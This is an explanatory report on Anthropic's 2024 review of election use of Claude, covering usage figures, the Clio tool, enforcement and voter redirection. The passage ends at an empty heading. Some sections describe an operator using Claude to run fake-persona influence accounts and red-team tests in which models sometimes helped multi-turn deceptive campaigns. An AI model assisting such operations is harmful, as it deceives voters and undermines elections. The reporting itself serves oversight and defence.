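# Anthropic's December 2024 review of how Claude was used in elections

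## What the review reported and how it counted election conversations

Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* briefly describes how people used Claude, the company's AI chatbot, during that year's elections and what the company did about misuse. Anthropic published it on 12 December 2024, five weeks after the US presidential election.

Claude at that time worked much like OpenAI's ChatGPT. A user typed a question or pasted in a document, which could be up to 500 pages long according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to roll out new features for combating election misinformation* (2024), and Claude replied in text. It did not produce pictures, audio or video. Individuals used it through Claude.ai, a website and app with free and paid (Pro) plans. Companies built it into their own products through an API (a programming interface), bought from Anthropic (first party) or through a cloud provider (third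 party). Anthropic's Usage Policy prohibited political campaigning and election interference.

More than half of the world's population would vote in 2024, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024). It was the first major election cycle in which generative AI was widely available. Much of the worry was about deepfakes, which are convincing fake images, audio or video of real people. On 16 February, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other firms signed an accord against deceptive AI election content at the Munich Security Conference, according to the law and policy site Just Security. Anthropic joined the same day and set out its own election programme. The programme had three parts: rules on election uses and their enforcement, tests of how the models responded to attempted misuse, and a way to direct people who asked about voting to authoritative sources.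 The December review covered all three parts and added figures on how Claude was used.

### The usage figures

Anthropic put election-related activity at less than 0.5% of overall use across Claude.ai and both kinds of API, rising to just over 1% in the weeks before the US vote. On Claude.ai, less than 1% of conversations touched on elections, with a noticeable rise in the week of 2 to 8 November, which included polling day.

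In about two-thirds of the election-related conversations, users asked Claude to analyse or explain political systems, policies, current events, or data such as voting patterns. Fewer involved translating election information or creating teaching material about democracy and government. A small proportion broke the Usage Policy.

These numbers do not all describe the same thing.

| What Anthropic reported | Products | Period |
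|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.5% of overall use | Claude.ai, first-party and third-party API | No dates; apparently the year as a whole |
| Just over 1% of total use | Claude.ai, first-party and third-party API | Weeks before the US election, number not given |
| Less than 1% of conversations | Claude.ai | No dates |
| A noticeable rise | Claude.ai Free and Pro, US (from the chart's caption) | 2 to 8 November |
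| About two-thirds asked for analysis or explanation | Not stated, probably Claude.ai | Not stated, probably around the US election |

Two of the rows seem to conflict. Use across all products passed 1% before the election, while the figure for Claude.ai stays under 1%. The simpler explanation is that the Claude.ai figure averages over a longer period. If both figures covered the same weeks, API traffic would have been more political than the public's own chats, which seems unlikely for a service that companies build into their products. The units also differ, since the figure for all products is a share of "use" and the Claude.ai figure is a share of conversations. Software that calls an API often sends single requests rather than conversations.

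The review gives no sample size or margin of error for any of these figures. It does not include the question a model answered to decide whether a conversation was election-related, or explain how Anthropic counted use through the third-party API. The second omission is puzzling because the company's technical paper on its counting tool mentions Claude.ai traffic and a subset of first-party API traffic, but no traffic from the cloud providers. Anthropic may have counted that traffic another way or estimated it.

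### How Clio sorts conversations

Anthropic introduced the tool, Clio, in a post published the same day as the review (*Clio*, 2024). The name stands for "Claude insights and observations", and the post compares the tool to Google Trends, which shows what people search for but not who searched. The technical paper, *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), describes the method in full.

Clio starts from a random sample of conversations and extracts attributes that its developers call facets, such as the topic, the language or the number of turns. A simple program can count turns. For the topic, a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, reads the conversation and summarizes it in at most two sentences, leaving out names and other proper nouns.

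A second model then converts each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that can be treated as a point in space. Summaries with similar meanings get nearby points. The k-means algorithm groups these points into k clusters. It starts with k trial centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. Anthropic adjusts k to the sample size and keeps the exact values secret, because an abuser who knew them would know how much coordinated activity could pass without forming its own cluster.

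Next a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, names and describes each cluster. It reads 50 summaries from the cluster and the 50 nearest ones outside it, so that the title fits the cluster and distinguishes it from its neighbours. A big run yields thousands of clusters, too many to look through, so Claude arranges them in a hierarchy. It proposes broader headings, merges duplicates, assigns each cluster to the best-fitting heading, and renames the headings to match the clusters assigned to them. The number of groups shrinks by the same ratio at each level, for example from 1,000 to 100 to 10.

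In one of the paper's worked examples, taken from a public collection of chatbot conversations, a user pasted in a multiple-choice question about the American colonists' grievances against England. Clio grouped it with multiple-choice questions on history and politics, then with multiple-choice questions in general, and finally under academic help, a heading that no longer shows the conversation involved politics. Estimating the share of election conversations from Clio's top headings would miss many like this one, which is presumably one reason Anthropic asked a separate question about each conversation when it studied the US election.

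Four safeguards keep private details away from analysts:

1. The model that writes the summaries has instructions to omit them.
2. Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or too few conversations.
3. The model that describes the clusters has the same instruction to omit private details.
4. A model reads the finished descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

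Tamkin and colleagues checked these safeguards on 5,000 conversations. They found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions.

To test Clio's accuracy on conversations with known topics, Anthropic had Claude write 19,476 chats in 15 languages, spread over 20 broad topics such as financial planning. Clio summarised and clustered the chats without seeing the topics, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20. It got 94% right, compared with the 5% expected from random guessing. On a second set of 19,488 chats about harmful subjects, it got 84% right. The paper attributes part of the drop to the test data, because Claude was evasive when writing about these subjects. Staff also read 200 real conversations, half of which the company's safety systems had flagged, and judged 96% of Clio's summaries accurate.

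These results are good, and they support claims that depend on summaries and clusters, such as "about two-thirds asked for analysis or explanation". They have less bearing on the share of conversations that concern elections, which depends on an earlier step.

### The election run

In the months before the 2024 vote, Anthropic used Clio to look for risks it had not anticipated. Claude 3 Haiku first checked whether each conversation in a sample related to US politics, voting, democratic participation or the 2024 US election, "even if only loosely". Clio then clustered the conversations that did, and members of the company's Trust and Safety team reviewed the clusters.

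Most of what Tamkin and colleagues report from these runs is benign. One cluster was titled "Analyze and explain U.S. political system and processes", which matches the main use in the review. Another was "Assist with academic data analysis and research", which suggests that searching for "loosely" related conversations brought in some that had little to do with elections. When some clusters looked suspicious, staff ran Clio again, read a limited number of conversations themselves and in some cases removed accounts.

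They could do so because, in safety runs, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy audit, and authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts. Research runs keep both safeguards and don't allow this tracing. Anthropic deliberately made safety runs different, since a rule that hides small groups of users would also hide a small group of people breaking the rules together.

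The paper lists its main runs with their sample sizes and dates, including the one million conversations from October 2024 used for the general picture of Claude.ai use. The election run is not on the list. The paper also describes two sampling methods, one of which gives long conversations more weight than short ones, but it does not link either method to the election work. If political conversations with Claude tend to be longer than others, the choice of method would change the share of conversations counted as election-related.

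The caption of the review's chart refers to election-related conversations in the US, but Tamkin and colleagues state that Clio does not support analysis by geography. Anthropic may have selected US traffic before running Clio, or the caption may refer to conversations about the US election, wherever the users were.

The accuracy of the screen matters more than any of this, because elections are a rare topic. Suppose that 500 of 100,000 conversations (0.5%) concern elections, and that the model catches all of them but mislabels one in 200 of the rest as election-related. That adds about 498 false cases and doubles the measured share to about 1%. The paper tests the summaries, the harm ratings and the clusters, but it reports no error rate for the election screen, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the true share in 2024 was above or below the published one.

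The developers also acknowledge that Clio cannot prove a kind of behaviour is absent, since pipeline errors or a careful adversary could hide it. Clio finds patterns across many conversations and cannot reliably spot a single case of extreme misuse. Nor can it establish what a user intended or what happens after the conversation ends. Tamkin and colleagues therefore treat its output as a starting point for investigation. The same caution applies to the review. A low share of election conversations is decent evidence that ordinary election use was uncommon, but much weaker evidence about what a few determined people did.

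### What the 2026 counts add

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and has been more open about its weaknesses. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* says that results are sensitive to how a researcher words a question, and that the errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. The *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports, for example, that the company withheld one set of answers from researchers at Oxford because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions.

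The number of conversations counted as election-related depends on the definition used. For example, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on 250,000 US conversations on Claude.ai, which EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) describes as a random sample from 21 to 27 September. Politics, public policy or social issues came up in 5.75% of them, or about 14,375 conversations. Elections or voting specifically were the subject of 0.51%, or about 1,275, so the broader definition gives a count about eleven times as large.

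Sampling error explains almost none of this gap. For a share p in a random sample of n conversations, the usual 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n). Here, that is 0.03 percentage points for the narrow figure and 0.09 for the broad one. These margins don't account for mistakes by the model that sorted the conversations.

The 2024 review reported that under 1% of Claude.ai conversations were "election-related". The published documents do not specify which question Anthropic used to classify conversations. If it used the broad question from the Clio paper, the figure is comparable to the 5.75%, which would mean political use grew a great deal in two years. If it used a narrower question, the figure is comparable to the 0.51%, which would mean the share hardly changed.

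According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about one in ten US Claude.ai conversations on polling day, 3 November, were broadly political, and over 5% were specifically about voting or elections. The broad share had nearly doubled since September, and the narrower share had grown about tenfold. Political conversations unrelated to elections made up around 5% of the total both times, so the vote accounts for nearly all of the rise.

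The "over 5%" reported for 2026 and the "just over 1%" reported for 2024 don't show that election use grew fivefold, because they were measured differently. The 2026 figure covers US users of Claude.ai on the busiest single day of the cycle. The 2024 figure covers several weeks, includes all API traffic, and has no stated limit to the US. Anthropic also says Claude had more users in 2026 than during any earlier US election, and those users may differ from the people who tried it in 2024. Measuring the change would require daily figures for US Claude.ai users, classified by the same question in both years, which Anthropic has not published.

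Comparisons within a year are safer. In both 2024 and 2026, the share of election conversations rose as the vote approached, and most people wanted information. In the September sample, requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of conversations, 25 at most, and EconoTimes notes that this was the upper end of Anthropic's 95% confidence interval. People more often asked where candidates stood on an issue. But Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help weighing their options or deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures, which get little news coverage. The review has no comparable breakdown for 2024.

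*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an outside analysis published in 2026 by the newsletter Free Systems, took a different approach and found a similar pattern. It used the Anthropic Economic Index, a public dataset of aggregate figures on Claude use. In April and May, politics made up about 0.5% of US conversations and ranked 66th of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. Only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. Nearly half ended in an explanation, compared with fewer than a fifth of other conversations.

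Free Systems also tried to isolate the effect of an election. Eleven states held congressional primaries in May, and eight of them had enough political conversations to appear in the dataset for both April and May. In those eight states, the political share of conversations rose from about 0.4% in April to 0.5% in May, while it barely changed in 22 states with later primaries. Subtracting the second change from the first gives an effect of about 0.1 percentage points, which Free Systems reports as an increase of roughly 20%. Because eight states is a small sample, Free Systems ran the same comparison on 210 topics, and only two rose more than politics. The true effect may be larger, because Google searches for "primary election" had already increased in the eight states in April.

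Free Systems used Anthropic's data to forecast that politics would reach about 0.7% of Claude conversations in November. Anthropic's own figure for polling day was 10%, so two analyses of the company's data again differ by a factor of ten or more. The higher figure does not refute the forecast, because the Index gives each conversation one main topic, while Anthropic counted every conversation that touched on politics. Polling day is also bound to be above the average for the month.

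These figures are all shares of conversations, so they don't show how many people had them. One user may open a dozen chats about a single ballot, while another may ask one question about a judge in a year of using Claude for work. Surveys count people instead. Pew Research Center's *How Americans Followed the 2026 Midterm Results* reports that 8% of US adults used chatbots, from any company, for information about the midterms, and that most of them looked for information about candidates or issues.

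## Which political uses were banned and what enforcement found

Most of the election-related violations Anthropic saw on Claude.ai in 2024 involved political campaigning. The company's election rule banned honest persuasion as well as deception, so much of this activity would have been ordinary, lawful work for a party volunteer.

### The rule of June 2024

The rule in force for the second half of 2024 comes from Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect on 6 June. It applied to every user, from individuals on Claude.ai to companies building on the API, and it prohibited five things:

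1. promoting a candidate, party, issue or position, including asking for votes, money or public support
2. lobbying officials over laws, regulations or policies
3. running campaigns that use false or misleading information to discredit people or institutions
4. inciting, glorifying or helping the disruption of elections, for example by targeting voting machines or obstructing the count
5. generating false or misleading information about election law, candidates or how to take part, or discouraging people from voting

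The bans on promotion and lobbying applied even to truthful messages. A leaflet that accurately described a council candidate's record and asked for votes would have broken the rules. A notice giving false polling hours would also have been banned, even if its writer favoured no candidate. A neutral comparison of two manifestos was allowed, and it resembled the most common election use that Anthropic found.

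Other cases are harder to classify. A comparison of manifestos that covers only the issues on which one party looks strong is close to promotion, and the policy has no test for when it becomes promotion. A student who asks for a debate speech in favour of letting 16-year-olds vote is advocating a position. A citizen who wants help with a letter urging a legislator to reject a bill is arguably lobbying, since the clause covered direct communication with officials. The review gives no examples of violations, so it is unclear whether staff ever acted on requests like these.

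Deceptive uses often broke other parts of the policy too. Separate clauses prohibited fake personas, impersonation of real entities, unauthorised access to voting machines and coordinated malicious activity across several accounts. According to Anthropic, the May 2024 revision of the policy addressed voter targeting, but the election clauses don't mention it. Sending tailored appeals to chosen voters was a breach because the appeals were promotion. Sorting voters into profiles without writing to them was less clearly a breach, unless the user inferred their political views from biometric data, which another clause prohibited.

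### How Anthropic looked for breaches

Four weeks before the US vote, Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) described how automated systems enforced the policy and people audited those systems. The following spring, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) gave a little more detail about the classifiers, which analyse users' requests and evaluate Claude's replies either before or after the user receives them. A check before delivery can stop a harmful reply, but after delivery the company can only act against the account.

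Anthropic's response depended partly on the product. On Claude.ai, it used "prompt modifications", a term it doesn't explain. This usually means adding instructions to the text that reaches the model so that it declines a request or answers more carefully. On its own API, Anthropic audited what customers were using Claude for. For customers who reached Claude through Amazon Web Services or Google Cloud, it worked with those firms to detect and limit election-related harm, presumably because the cloud provider holds the customer's account.

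The Usage Policy allowed Anthropic to throttle, suspend or terminate the access of users who violated it. The October post describes suspension as a step in "some extreme cases". The review also mentions warnings, which the policy does not list, and account bans for some repeat violators.

Clio supplied leads for this process, but staff read some of the conversations before removing accounts rather than relying on cluster titles alone.

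### About 100 enforcement actions

Anthropic counted about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide over the year. It doesn't say how many were warnings and how many were bans, though its remark that bans came "in some cases" suggests that warnings were more common. It also doesn't say how many people were involved, and a user who was warned and later banned may count as two actions.

The count does establish that the rule was more than words on a page, since Anthropic found some violations and acted on them. It is a poor guide to how much misuse there was. The number of actions is the product of three quantities:

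actions = breaches × share detected × share of detected breaches that led to a penalty

Only the number of enforcement actions is public, not the number of breaches or the share that Anthropic caught and penalised. One hundred actions could mean that it penalised 80% of 125 breaches or 1% of 10,000. Hiring more reviewers would also raise the number of actions, even if users' behaviour stayed the same.

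The review's other statements suggest that penalties may have followed only some of the breaches. Clio's general study of Claude.ai drew on one million conversations from October 2024. If 0.5% of them, or 5,000, were election-related, and one in a hundred of those broke the rules, that one month's sample would contain 50 violations, half the year's total of enforcement actions. So either the "small proportion" of violating conversations was well below one in a hundred, or many violations led to something milder than a warning, such as a refusal from Claude. Both rates in this example are invented, but any plausible rates would raise the same difficulty.

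The review does not establish that most of the 100 actions were for campaigning. Its remark about campaigning describes violations in Claude.ai conversations, whereas the count of actions is global and has no stated limit to one product. If staff reserved penalties for serious cases, deception could make up a larger share of the actions than of the violations. A breakdown by type would be more useful than a more exact total, because the same total could consist mostly of warnings to volunteers writing leaflets or mostly of bans for false polling information.

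### The narrower rule of 2025

Anthropic dropped the blanket ban within a year of the review. Its *Usage policy update* (2025), published on 15 August, announced that from 15 September the policy would prohibit political uses that are deceptive or disruptive to democratic processes, or that involve voter and campaign targeting. The company still thought the ban had been appropriate when the risks of AI-generated political content were unknown, but users had complained that it got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing.

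A ban on all campaigning is easier to enforce than a ban on deception, because a classifier only has to recognise that a text promotes somebody. To enforce a ban on deception, it has to determine whether a claim is false or who is really speaking, and often neither is clear from the request. But the blanket ban mostly burdened honest users. A first-time candidate who has no paid writer gains more from help with a leaflet than a national party does.

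The table below applies both rules to the same examples. The entries follow from the published wording and, for the later rule, from how Anthropic tests its models. They are not rulings by the company.

| Use of Claude | Rule from June 2024 | Rule from September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral comparison of manifestos | Allowed | Allowed |
| Honest leaflet for a council candidate | Banned | Allowed |
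| Letter urging a legislator to reject a bill | Arguably banned as lobbying | Apparently allowed |
| Appeals tailored to profiles of individual voters | Banned as promotion | Banned as voter targeting |
| Fake accounts posing as a candidate's supporters | Banned | Banned |
| False notice of polling hours | Banned | Banned |

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the source for the leaflet entry, describes a test of 600 prompts from that spring. Half were harmful requests, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and half were legitimate ones, such as creating campaign content. A model that refused to write the leaflet was following the policy in 2024, but the same refusal would count as an error in the 2026 test.

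Claude Opus 4.7 handled all 600 prompts appropriately, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled all but one (99.8%). The models did less well in simulated influence operations, where the tester works towards a deceptive campaign over several turns. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. If failures were independent, a persistent operator would succeed about once in every 10 to 17 tries. Anthropic points out that the deployed models also run with extra monitoring and a system prompt, which should lower the risk.

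Anthropic also tested for the first time whether a model could plan and run an influence campaign from start to finish without human prompting. With their training and safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. To measure raw ability, the company repeated the tasks without the safeguards, and only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half. Anthropic judged that both would still need substantial human direction. These results suggest that refusals limited the models more than lack of skill did, at least for the two strongest models of that spring.

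The rule change also affects how to read the violation rate for 2026. Anthropic found requests that broke its election rules in about 0.002% of the 250,000 US conversations in its September sample. That is about five conversations, or roughly one in 250 of those specifically about elections or voting. With so few cases, chance could greatly affect the measured rate. If the sample contained five violations, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 0.0006% to 0.005%. If the 0.002% is the upper end of a confidence interval, like the figure for voting advice, the sample may have contained only one violation.

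This rate is not comparable to the 100 actions of 2024. It counts requests, including any that Claude refused, from one week of US traffic on one product. The rules also differed. Honest campaigning was the main kind of violation in 2024 if most of the campaigners were truthful, and it would now mostly count as legitimate use. A fall in recorded violations could therefore have come entirely from the new definition. Anthropic's statement after the midterms that misuse had remained rare also refers to the narrower rule.

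### An influence operation found in March 2025

Four months after the review, Anthropic published the most detailed case so far of political misuse of Claude. An operator had used Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts on Facebook and X for paying clients in several countries, a business Anthropic called "influence-as-a-service".

In this operation, Claude created a persona with fixed political leanings for each account and wrote replies in that persona's language. It decided whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore other people's posts, according to the client's aims. Anthropic considered this the most novel part, since earlier concern had centred on models writing propaganda rather than directing the accounts that spread it. Claude also wrote prompts for image generators and evaluated the resulting images.

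The Hacker News (2025), a computer security trade publication, gives more detail from Anthropic's full report. The operator stored the personas in JSON, a structured text format, which kept each one consistent across platforms and made its history easy to track. When real users accused an account of being a bot, it had instructions to answer with humour or sarcasm. Anthropic identified at least four campaigns. One promoted the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business and criticised European regulation. Others supported Albanian figures, attacked opposition politicians in an unnamed European country, or backed political figures and development projects in Kenya.

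Although none of their posts went viral, the accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones. Anthropic thought the operator wanted long-term engagement rather than viral posts. The narratives resembled those of state-affiliated campaigns, but Anthropic did not confirm who was behind them. All the clients' campaigns were aimed outside the United States.

*Incident 1054* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, dates the detection to March 2025. Anthropic's investigators used classifiers alongside Clio and a related method, hierarchical summarization, in which a model summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries. They banned the accounts involved. Anthropic describes this investigative work as a safety net for harms that its standard detection misses.

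None of the published accounts gives a start date. An operator who valued persistence may well have been active for months before March, perhaps during the 2024 elections, but no evidence settles this. The case therefore does not refute the review's statement that "abuse vectors remain low", which reflected what Anthropic knew in December 2024, but it does make a small count less reassuring. If Anthropic had caught this operator a few months earlier, the ban might have counted as one of the 100 cases, with the same weight as a warning to someone who wanted a leaflet.

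The case also shows how hard the 2025 rule is to enforce one request at a time. Many of the posts expressed moderate political views, and each could have passed as honest political writing. They were deceptive because they came from fake accounts made to look like they belonged to real people. To detect this, investigators need to look across many requests from the same operator.

### Promises under the tech accord

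Every enforcement figure so far comes from Anthropic. The closest thing to an outside check was the accord that Anthropic and other technology firms signed in Munich in February 2024. PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* noted at the time that the accord had no binding requirements. Rachel Orey of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, credited the firms for signing but said they would need watching to see whether they followed through.

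In *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, compared the companies' reports with their promises. The 27 companies had made eight commitments, including to assess their models for election risks, respond to deceptive content and be open about their policies. They had three chances to report progress: a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, an update on the accord's website in September, and a request from the Center in December. About 85% of the companies gave Warner some information, but fewer than half responded to either of the other two. Six companies answered all three, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI but not Anthropic.

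Anthropic's reply to Warner covered seven of the eight commitments and omitted the one on educating the public, which the Brennan Center rated as "not met." That rating does not necessarily mean Anthropic broke the commitment. The Center's appendix on method, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), explains that the label applied both when a company broke a promise and when it failed to mention one. About two-thirds of all "not met" ratings were given because a company had submitted no report.

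The Brennan Center's good ratings are based on company claims that it did not verify. It criticised the accord for having no agreed measures of progress and no way for outsiders to audit it, and recommended that signatories to any future accord pay into a common fund for independent audits. An auditor with access to Anthropic's enforcement records could have distinguished warnings from bans, and honest campaigners from deceptive ones.

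## Sending voters to official sources

Anthropic's rules could stop people from using Claude to spread false polling hours, but they didn't address Claude's own mistakes about them. For those, the company relied mainly on redirection, which means offering people who ask about voting a link to an official or nonpartisan source.

Suppose a user asks for the voter registration deadline in Ohio. A chatbot could refuse to answer, which leaves the user with nothing. It could give a date from its training data and warn that the date may be outdated. It could look up the current deadline and put it in the chat. Or it could redirect the user to a site that is kept up to date, which only helps if the user follows the link.

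Anthropic gave two reasons for this approach in February 2024. Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce false statements that sound plausible, and the company did not retrain Claude often enough to keep it current on the details of specific elections. A better model may hallucinate less, but its training data still won't include a deadline change made after that data ended. Claude had no internet access at the time, so it couldn't look up such changes.

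### How the banner worked

Anthropic used a classifier and a set of rules to detect questions about voting on Claude.ai. A detected question from a US user triggered a pop-up with a link to TurboVote, a voter information service from the nonprofit Democracy Works. In May 2024, after Claude became available in the EU, Anthropic added a pop-up for users there with a link to the European Parliament's elections site. By December it was also sending people to the UK Electoral Commission and the French government's elections site.

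According to Anthropic, TurboVote had expanded by October to list all candidates for federal and state office, as well as ballot propositions, so a user who followed the link could find out who was running and where to vote.

The pop-up was optional, so Anthropic also rewarded the model during fine-tuning (extra training on a narrower task) for recommending official sources in its replies. This training mattered most for people who used Claude through another company's product, where the Claude.ai pop-up did not appear.

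### Testing the answers

Anthropic learned what needed fixing by working with outside specialists, in a process it calls Policy Vulnerability Testing. Anthropic's *Testing and mitigating elections-related risks* (6 June 2024) names one of them, Isabelle Frances-Wright of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies disinformation and extremism.

In each round, Anthropic and the specialists first chose a subject, such as voting procedures or the even treatment of candidates. The specialists then wrote prompts and tried each one several times. They started with questions an ordinary voter might ask, like how to register in Cape Town for the South African election, and moved on to deliberate attempts at misuse. They recorded Claude's replies alongside the correct answers, then met with Anthropic to review them and decide which faults to fix first.

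In an early round of testing, Anthropic found that an older version of Claude sometimes gave wrong or outdated registration rules. That round led to about ten changes, including longer answers to sensitive questions and no personal "opinions" on controversial political topics. Anthropic had completed more than a dozen rounds by the end of 2024, and it tested Claude before elections in India, South Africa, Mexico, Britain, France and the EU. During the US election period, it checked daily how Claude responded to misinformation narratives.

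Testing by hand is slow, so Anthropic also built automated tests. It gave a language model a few of the specialists' questions as examples and had it write hundreds more in the same format. One set had over 700 questions about how EU elections are run. Staff picked 64 of them at random and judged 89% relevant.

Anthropic responded to this noise by pointing to the large size of the question set. A large set reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct for questions that are consistently off topic. This flaw matters less when comparing models, because every model was tested on the same questions.

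The company used this test to measure two changes:

- **Mentioning the knowledge cutoff.** Anthropic added the date at which Claude's training data ended to the system prompt and reported a 47.2% improvement in how often Claude mentioned it where appropriate. The comparison covered Claude 2, a research version of Claude 3 Opus without the system prompt, and the public version of Claude 3 Opus with it.
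- **Recommending authoritative sources.** After the fine-tuning, Anthropic reported a 10.4% improvement in how often the model referred people to such sources where appropriate. Here it compared Claude 2 with Claude 3 Opus.

The post does not make clear whether these are percentage points or relative increases. If a model had mentioned its cutoff in 40% of the relevant answers, a relative increase of 47.2% would raise that to 59%, while an increase of 47.2 percentage points would raise it to 87%.

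The second result is also weak evidence for the fine-tuning. Claude 3 Opus was a new and more capable model, and it might have recommended official sources more often than Claude 2 even without the fine-tuning. A fair test would compare Opus with and without it. Anthropic did test Opus with and without the system prompt, but does not say in the review whether the 47.2% comes from that comparison or from the one with Claude 2.

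Both figures measure what Claude mentioned in its answers. A reply that gives the wrong deadline can still pass both checks if it states Claude's knowledge cutoff date and recommends the electoral commission.

### The French snap election

The review's one case study concerns the French parliamentary elections of 2024, which were not in Claude's training data. President Emmanuel Macron called them on 9 June, with the first round three weeks later. Before his announcement, the next regular parliamentary election was due in 2027, so a model with older training data could reasonably but wrongly have given that year when asked when France would vote.

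Anthropic responded by making the knowledge cutoff clearer in both the system prompt and the election banner. The system prompt already included the cutoff before Macron announced the French election, though the review could give the impression that the election prompted Anthropic to add it. The post of 6 June, three days before the announcement, quotes a sentence telling Claude to answer as a well-informed person from August 2023, its cutoff date, would. The sentence adds that Claude "can let the human know this when relevant".

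This wording probably contributed to the problem. A well-informed person in August 2023 would have said 2027, and the instruction left the model to judge when a warning was relevant. After the French election, the wording or prominence of the notice must have changed, along with its appearance in the banner.

The review gives the cutoff as April 2024, not August 2023. The most likely explanation is a change of model, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released later in June, had the April 2024 cutoff. A model with either cutoff would not have known about an election called in June.

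The review illustrates the improvement with one answer from Claude Opus before the change and one from the new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet after it. Both the model and the prompt differ, so readers cannot tell which of them improved the answer. Anthropic released that version of Sonnet in October, more than three months after the French voted. The review says the clearer notices "helped users better understand model limitations", but it gives no measurement of what users understood.

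### How many voters followed the link

The review does not report how often the banner appeared, so readers cannot tell how many voting questions the classifier caught. It also does not report how many people clicked on the banner, which would show whether users wanted to leave the chat. Nor does it report whether those who clicked found the right information.

There is reason to doubt that many users visited the official sources. Democracy Works' *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* (2026) cites research showing that people rarely click source links after reading an AI summary in search results. Democracy Works has an interest in this argument because it supplies election data to AI companies. A banner is also more noticeable than a source link, so users may click it more often. Still, a user who already has an answer has little reason to look for another.

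OpenAI published more than Anthropic did. It reported in November 2024 that in the month before the US vote, about one million ChatGPT responses had directed people to CanIVote.org, a site run by state election officials. On election day and the day after, about two million responses encouraged people who asked about results to check news organisations such as the Associated Press. These figures give a sense of scale that Anthropic's review lacks, but like the review, they don't show how many people visited the sites.

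### What outsiders found in 2024

The most prominent outside test took place in January 2024, shortly before Anthropic announced its banner. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes a workshop where more than 40 state and local election officials and AI experts put 26 questions to Claude, Gemini, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral. None of the five models produced the correct answer that Texas bars voters from wearing campaign clothing, such as a MAGA hat, at the polls.

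The testers rated the answers for bias, accuracy, completeness and harmfulness. Across all five models combined, they judged just over half of the answers inaccurate and 40% harmful, according to The Daily Beast's *Study Finds AI Models Gave False, Harmful Answers About Elections*.

The test could not have measured redirection and is better read as evidence of why Claude needed a banner. According to the AI Democracy Projects' full report (2024), the team built its own software portal to question the models, which almost certainly means that it used their APIs. Anthropic also had not yet released the banner. PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading* reported that Alex Sanderford, Anthropic's Trust and Safety lead, pointed to the coming banner when asked about the findings.

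In September 2024, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a policy group in Washington, published *Generating Confusion*, a report on voting with a disability. CDT gave 77 prompts to five chatbots, including Claude 3 Opus, and more than a third of the answers contained incorrect information. Anthropic had by then trained Opus to recommend official sources, but an answer that recommends them can still contain errors.

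### From a link to an answer

Claude could search the web by the 2026 midterms, which removed the main technical reason for sending voters elsewhere. In April 2026, Anthropic tested whether Claude would search when a question called for it. The company wrote more than 200 prompts about candidates, dates, polling and voting procedures, each in three versions. Claude Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched 95% of the time.

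Anthropic concluded that users were "consistently routed to up-to-date information". The test supports a narrower claim, because it recorded whether the model searched, not whether its answer was right. A 92% search rate on 600 prompts also means the model did not search for about 48 of them and could rely only on its training data.

Searching also introduces errors. Local voting rules can differ from county to county, and ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) warns of "data voids", subjects with so little reliable information that a hostile actor can fill the gap and influence what chatbots tell people. False pages can cause errors even when they aren't malicious. Wilkins's *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (2026) reports that *The Washington Post* examined 3,000 voter guides written by chatbots in October 2026 and usually traced their false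 voting information to other AI-generated websites.

Anthropic kept the banner, which again linked US users to TurboVote, and planned a similar one for Brazil's elections. In October it announced that Claude.ai would answer some voting questions itself, using data from Democracy Works. EconoTimes reported that users could ask where to vote and what identification to bring, and would get answers for their own state. Claude would also retrieve the latest official tally when asked about results.

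The data come from state and local election offices. Democracy Works staff check the information and put it into a standard format that software can read. They update it when, for example, a polling place moves because of an emergency. According to Democracy Works (2026), the collection covers elections in jurisdictions with more than 5,000 people.

Democracy Works distinguishes platforms that answer directly, platforms that point voters elsewhere, and hybrids that do both. Claude.ai changed from pointing voters elsewhere to doing both. The change makes sense if few people click the links, since a correct answer in the chat reaches everyone who asks. But it also gives Claude more chances to make mistakes, because Claude has to pick the right state and election and then restate the rule without altering it, whereas TurboVote shows voters the information as its staff entered it.

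Other companies did the same. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI announced on 20 October that Democracy Works data was live in ChatGPT, with links to official sources, and that live vote counts would come from the Associated Press. Google also used Democracy Works data, according to Richardson in *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*. Three of the largest chatbot companies therefore came to depend on one nonprofit for much of their voting information, so both corrections and mistakes in its data can reach all three quickly.

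### Accuracy before the midterms

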